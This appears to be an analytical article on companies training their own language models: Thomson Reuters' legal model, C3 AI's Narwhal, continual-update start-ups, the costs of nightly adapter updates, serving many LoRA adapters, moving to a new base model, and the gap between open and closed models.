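| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 |
| All tests, average | 73.0 | 78.5 | 77.2 |

The training clearly improved performance on legal and tax questions. Chen and colleagues describe coding as the only area with mild forgetting, but their results also show losses in factuality and robustness.

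They also report that the model improved at things they hadn't set out to teach it. The evidence for this is weak. Its average on general tests rose from 73.5 to 76.7, but most of the rise came from one test of reading long documents, where its score went from 53.0 to 75.3. Without that test, the average rose only from 76.0 to 76.9. The model had already scored 74.6 on that test after the change of values, before it read any of the legal material. A small change to its political answers is unlikely to have taught it to read long documents, so the low starting score may reflect a problem with how the test ran on the original model.

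A company's lead from training its own model can shrink quickly when a better base model appears. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, almost matched the average legal score of Thomson's model without any training on Thomson's material. GLM-5.2 is nearly twice as large, so it needs more hardware, but Thomson could presumably improve it with the same methods.

Thomson Reuters also tested the model together with its databases. In more than 3,000 blind comparisons, experts preferred this system to each of five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. In a test of research reports, 83% of its claims were supported by the sources it cited, compared with 65% and 68% for two leading competitors, Kardos-Nyheim writes. But this system searched the company's legal databases, while the competitors searched the open web. The results are good evidence for the product as a whole, but they don't show how much of its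 advantage came from the training and how much from better sources.

Joel Hron, Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer, told Lorica that its Thomson model handles 5% to 10% of the AI processing in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant. The model mainly reviews large collections of contracts. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do much of the remaining processing. Thomson Reuters (2026) says it doesn't train the model on customer data without explicit consent, so a lawyer's correction doesn't automatically change the weights.

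The team took three months to go from its first experiments with this Qwen model to the finished versions, and expects to be faster next time. It has not published a schedule for further updates. EU rules may also apply to companies that train on this scale. The final run used 4.6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, about 14 times the European Commission's threshold for owners who can't find or estimate how much computing went into the original model.

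Thomson Reuters trained a smaller model too, starting from a Qwen model with 35 billion weights. Training took 35,207 processor hours, or about $180,000 at the same hourly cost. Its legal average rose from 72.7 to 75.2, and its coding score fell from 39.8 to 37.4. Anyone can download the model, but only for academic and other non-commercial use.

### C3 AI and other specialised models

C3 AI, which sells software for building business applications, had a stronger reason to train a model. Its programmers describe data with the company's own Type System, which doesn't appear in public training data. With retrieval alone, only 11% of attempts passed the company's internal coding tests. Agents and tools raised the pass rate of leading models to about 60%, but each response took roughly two minutes.

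The company then trained its own model, Narwhal, which handles C3-specific coding, documentation and customer support. It has trained five generations of Narwhal as better open models came out. Lorica takes these figures from C3 AI's own account. They show why the company wanted a trained model, but not how much better the trained model is. Most of the improvement up to 60% came from letting models use tools and work in several steps, which an owner can do without training.

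Other companies have trained models for particular fields. Cisco trained Llama 3.1 8B on billions of tokens about cybersecurity, and ByteDance added a stage of e-commerce training to its model Valley3. Reddit wanted a model with enough knowledge of its communities to help moderate them, so it used Nova Forge, an Amazon service that supplies partly trained models and the infrastructure to continue training them. These projects are also periodic, and the resulting models usually do one part of the work alongside other models.

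### Companies that sell continual updates

Several start-ups want to make updates routine. Their plans are closer to online adaptation than Thomson is, but they have published far less evidence.

| Company | What it trains | How often the weights change | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engram | An adapter for each team | Not published | Its founders' earlier research, but no measurements from customers |
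| Trajectory | Each customer's model | Weekly, with hourly updates as a goal | No measured results in its founder's talk |
| Mind Lab | Several adapters on one fixed base model | With each release | Experiments with adapters, and benchmark scores for its model |

Engram launched publicly in June 2026 with $98 million in funding and partnerships with Microsoft, Notion and Harvey, as Quartz (2026) reported. It trains an adapter on a team's documents, conversations and feedback, so it needs access to the model's weights. Its founders told Sequoia Capital that they start with teams because teams have collected more material than individuals have, and in a more orderly way.

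The partnerships are at an early stage. Engram is developing agents for large Notion workspaces, and its work on Microsoft 365 is a pilot, according to AI Engineer. It is also developing models with Harvey that can find precedents across all of a law firm's client matters. But under the access rule that Bhatt and colleagues propose, only lawyers allowed to read every client's files could use an adapter trained on those files.

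Biderman illustrated Engram's claim of a hundredfold cut in tokens with a question about a company's people and priorities, which a trained model could answer in 100 tokens while a leading model would use 100,000. That example implies a thousandfold cut. Kleiner Perkins, an investor, says the trained model uses "as little as 1 to 10% of the tokens", a tenfold to hundredfold cut. Neither describes a test that produced these numbers. The saving depends on what the trained model is compared with, because a model that rereads everything uses far more tokens than one that retrieves a few passages. The founders' research on Cartridges and Active Reading included measurements, but on public documents and benchmarks, not on a customer's daily work.

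Trajectory records how people correct, repeat or undo an agent's work and uses this to improve the model. MediaPost reports that the company now retrains models weekly and wants to update them hourly or after every interaction. According to AI Engineer's *Trajectory*, customers choose which data to use, then run their own tests on each update and approve it before release. Hourly updates would leave little time for that approval.

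In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, Trajectory's co-founder Arjun Karanam explained how the company decides what belongs in the weights. If a tool call keeps failing in the same way for everyone, the model should learn to use the tool properly. If one user never wants the agent to start a second agent, that preference should stay in the context window, as should a fact such as a company's removal from the stock exchange. The studies of memory and weights suggest a similar approach.

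Karanam also said that a company can learn from customers' data without training on it directly. The system generates artificial examples and checks that they have the same overall patterns as the real ones. This lowers the risk of a leak, but artificial examples can still repeat unusual details from the originals, so the owner has to check them too. Karanam didn't give measurements of how well any of this works. Sequoia Capital, which hosted the talk, led a $40 million investment in Trajectory, according to Simplify.

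Mind Lab, a Chinese research company, released a model called Macaron V1 in July 2026. According to Founder Park's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026), it adds four adapters of a billion weights each to GLM-5.2, whose own 744 billion weights stay fixed. One adapter is for conversation, and the others are for agent tasks, coding and generating user interfaces. Mind Lab says Macaron V1 is better than GLM-5.2 itself, according to Cheng's *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1*.

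The article calls the model a native continual learner. In practice, this means a developer can train another adapter and plug it in without changing the rest of the model, but not that the released model updates itself. Founder Park says no team has yet built the complete loop, in which a model acts, finds useful feedback and trains itself on that feedback after release.

Mind Lab reported that reinforcement learning with LoRA on a model with about a trillion weights took about a tenth of the computing power of full training. In another experiment, it trained 198 adapters for the same Qwen model with the same method, but varied the order of the data and which parts counted towards the loss. A single adapter solved 36.4% of the problems from a mathematics competition, and all 198 voting on each answer solved 48.7%. Much of that gain came from voting alone, because voting among repeated answers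 from one adapter reached 43.8%. Using different adapters added about five points, but required running the model 198 times for each problem.

### When does a nightly update pay for itself?

The arithmetic below is an illustration with invented prices, not a measurement. Suppose an assistant reads 20,000 tokens of company notes with every question, at $0.30 per million tokens. The notes then cost $0.006 per question. If a nightly update costs $3 and makes the notes unnecessary, the owner breaks even at

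daily cost of updates / saving per question = $3 / $0.006 = 500 questions a day

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Providers often charge much less for text that appears at the start of every prompt, because software can store the calculations for it. If that text costs a tenth of the normal price, the owner needs ten times as many questions to break even.

| Assumption | Saving per question | Cost per day | Questions per day to break even |
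|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly update | $0.006 | $3 | 500 |
| Nightly, but notes cached at a tenth of the price | $0.0006 | $3 | 5,000 |
| Nightly, but the adapter replaces only half of the notes | $0.003 | $3 | 1,000 |
| Nightly, plus half an hour of staff testing at $30 an hour | $0.006 | $18 | 3,000 |
| Weekly update | $0.006 | $0.43 | about 70 |
| Weekly update, with cached notes | $0.0006 | $0.43 | about 700 |

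The shop has about 200 conversations a day. If each contains one question, an adapter would save it $1.20 a day, enough to pay for a $3 update every week but not every night. If the notes are cached, the adapter would save only 12 cents a day, which wouldn't cover even a weekly update. At Thomson's average cost, $3 would buy about 35 minutes on one B200, enough for only a small update.

An owner who runs the model on its own machine doesn't pay per token, so shorter prompts save money only if the owner would otherwise have to buy another machine to handle the load. Shorter prompts may still give customers faster answers.

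A single mistake can wipe out these savings. If the update makes the assistant wrongly promise a refund on an $80 pair of boots, the company loses what it saved on about 13,000 questions. Saving tokens can't justify a project like Thomson. At $0.006 saved per question, it would take 75 million questions to repay the final run and 6.7 billion to repay the whole effort. The company has to earn that money back through better answers, lower running costs than commercial models, or control over its own product.

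### Many adapters on one server

One server can apply a different adapter to each request because it calculates the adapter's correction separately from the base model's output. If x is the input to a layer and the request comes from team c, the layer calculates

output = W x + B_c (A_c x)

The first part uses the same weights for everyone, so the server can calculate it for many teams' requests at once. It then calculates the second part with each team's own thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction adds less than 1% to the number of multiplications. The slowdown is larger than that, because the processor must fetch different adapters from memory and is less efficient at many small calculations than at one large one.

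At 16 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes. An adapter with 0.78% as many weights takes up about 125 megabytes, so adapters for 40 teams take up 5 gigabytes. The server can keep the most used adapters in the processor's memory and load the others from ordinary memory or disk when a request arrives. Fireworks, which runs models for other companies, serves hundreds of adapters on one base model, according to Founder Park.

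Full copies of a model are much harder to move around. A model the size of Thomson's takes up almost a terabyte, and starting one often took 20 minutes or more before Chen and colleagues cut the time to about five minutes.

Adapters make caching less effective. A server can store the keys and values it computes for a shared text, such as the staff handbook, but they depend on which adapter was active. Forty teams, each with its own adapter, generally need forty stored versions, while an unmodified model could use one version for everyone.

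The server also needs a way to choose an adapter for each request. If each team has its own adapter, the server can choose by the user's login. Macaron has to choose by the content of the request, so it uses a router that sends coding questions to the coding adapter. Its developers also offer a version with the coding adapter merged into the base model. According to *Macaron V1 Coding Venti*, the page describing that version, the merged model has no router or other adapters and lacks the features that support continual learning, including an unchanged base model.

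### Moving to a new base model

All adapters on a server depend on the same base model, so replacing that model means retraining them all. Sometimes an old adapter won't load because the new model's matrices have different sizes. Even if the sizes match, the adapter will usually give wrong results because it contains changes to particular weights, and those weights do something different in the new model.

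The two-weight model shows why. Its original weights were (1, 1), and training on both cases changed them to (3, −1), so an adapter would store the difference, (2, −2). Suppose a new base model has weights (0, 2), which give the right answer to the old case, since 0 + 2 = 2. Adding the old adapter changes the weights to (2, 0), which still give 2 for the old case but also give 2 for the new case, where the right answer is 3. The owner needs a different adapter, (3, −3), and has to train on the examples again to get it.

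The owner therefore has to keep everything that went into the old adapter:

- the original documents, with their dates and the people allowed to read them
- the training examples as plain text, because a new model may split words into different tokens
- the staff corrections, with the questions and answers they refer to
- the instructions used to generate study material, and the examples used for replay
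- the tests, with the old model's scores
- a record of where each example came from, so that a deleted customer's data doesn't return

Thomson Reuters keeps such a record automatically. Its catalogue shows which datasets, processing steps and earlier training runs contributed to each version of the model. The shop could do the same with a spreadsheet and a folder for each release.

Some settings don't carry over from one model to another. Chen and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each of their two models, using short trial runs. But they worked out their mixture of training data on much smaller Qwen and Llama models, using public text, and found that the effects were similar across models after merging. An owner can therefore compare datasets on a small model, at lower cost, before training a large one.

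Before retraining anything, the shop should give the new base model its notes and documents and run the usual tests. If the new model already does better than the old one with its adapter, the shop may not need an adapter. This is realistic, since GLM-5.2 nearly matched Thomson on legal tasks without the company's training.

A company could also ignore new base models and keep training its own latest version, which Chen and colleagues suggest could make it less dependent on outside developers. They leave open whether the improvements would add up over several generations or the model would drift until the company had to start again from a fresh one. Thomson Reuters has so far changed its base model "many times", according to Kardos-Nyheim, and plans to keep doing so.

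### How far open models trail closed ones

A company that trains an open-weight model gives up some general ability if the best closed models are ahead. Kardos-Nyheim says this gap is usually estimated at a few months, citing the research group Epoch AI and Stanford University's AI Index. Chen and colleagues describe it inconsistently, writing in one place that it has narrowed from years to months and in another that it has fallen from several months to much less. Both times they cite the same article from Britain's AI Security Institute, and the article's title refers only to cybersecurity skills.

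In their own tests, GLM-5.2 averaged 77.2, compared with 79.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, the best closed model in their main comparison. It was 1.4 points behind on coding and 6.4 points behind on general reasoning. The comparison left out Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released by June, so GLM-5.2 probably trailed the best closed model by more than this.

Training takes time, which can widen the gap. Chen and colleagues rate the Qwen model they started from as comparable to the best closed models of November 2025, and Thomson, the model they trained from it, came out nine months later. The extra training more than made up for the delay on many legal tasks, but on coding Thomson scored 39.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 57.4.

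An owner should therefore measure the gap on its own tasks. A model several months behind can answer a refund question, which requires the right policy and an order date. The gap matters more for an agent that writes software or plans a long project. Where privacy rules allow, the owner can send such work to a closed model, as CoCounsel does, and use its own model for the tasks it was trained for.
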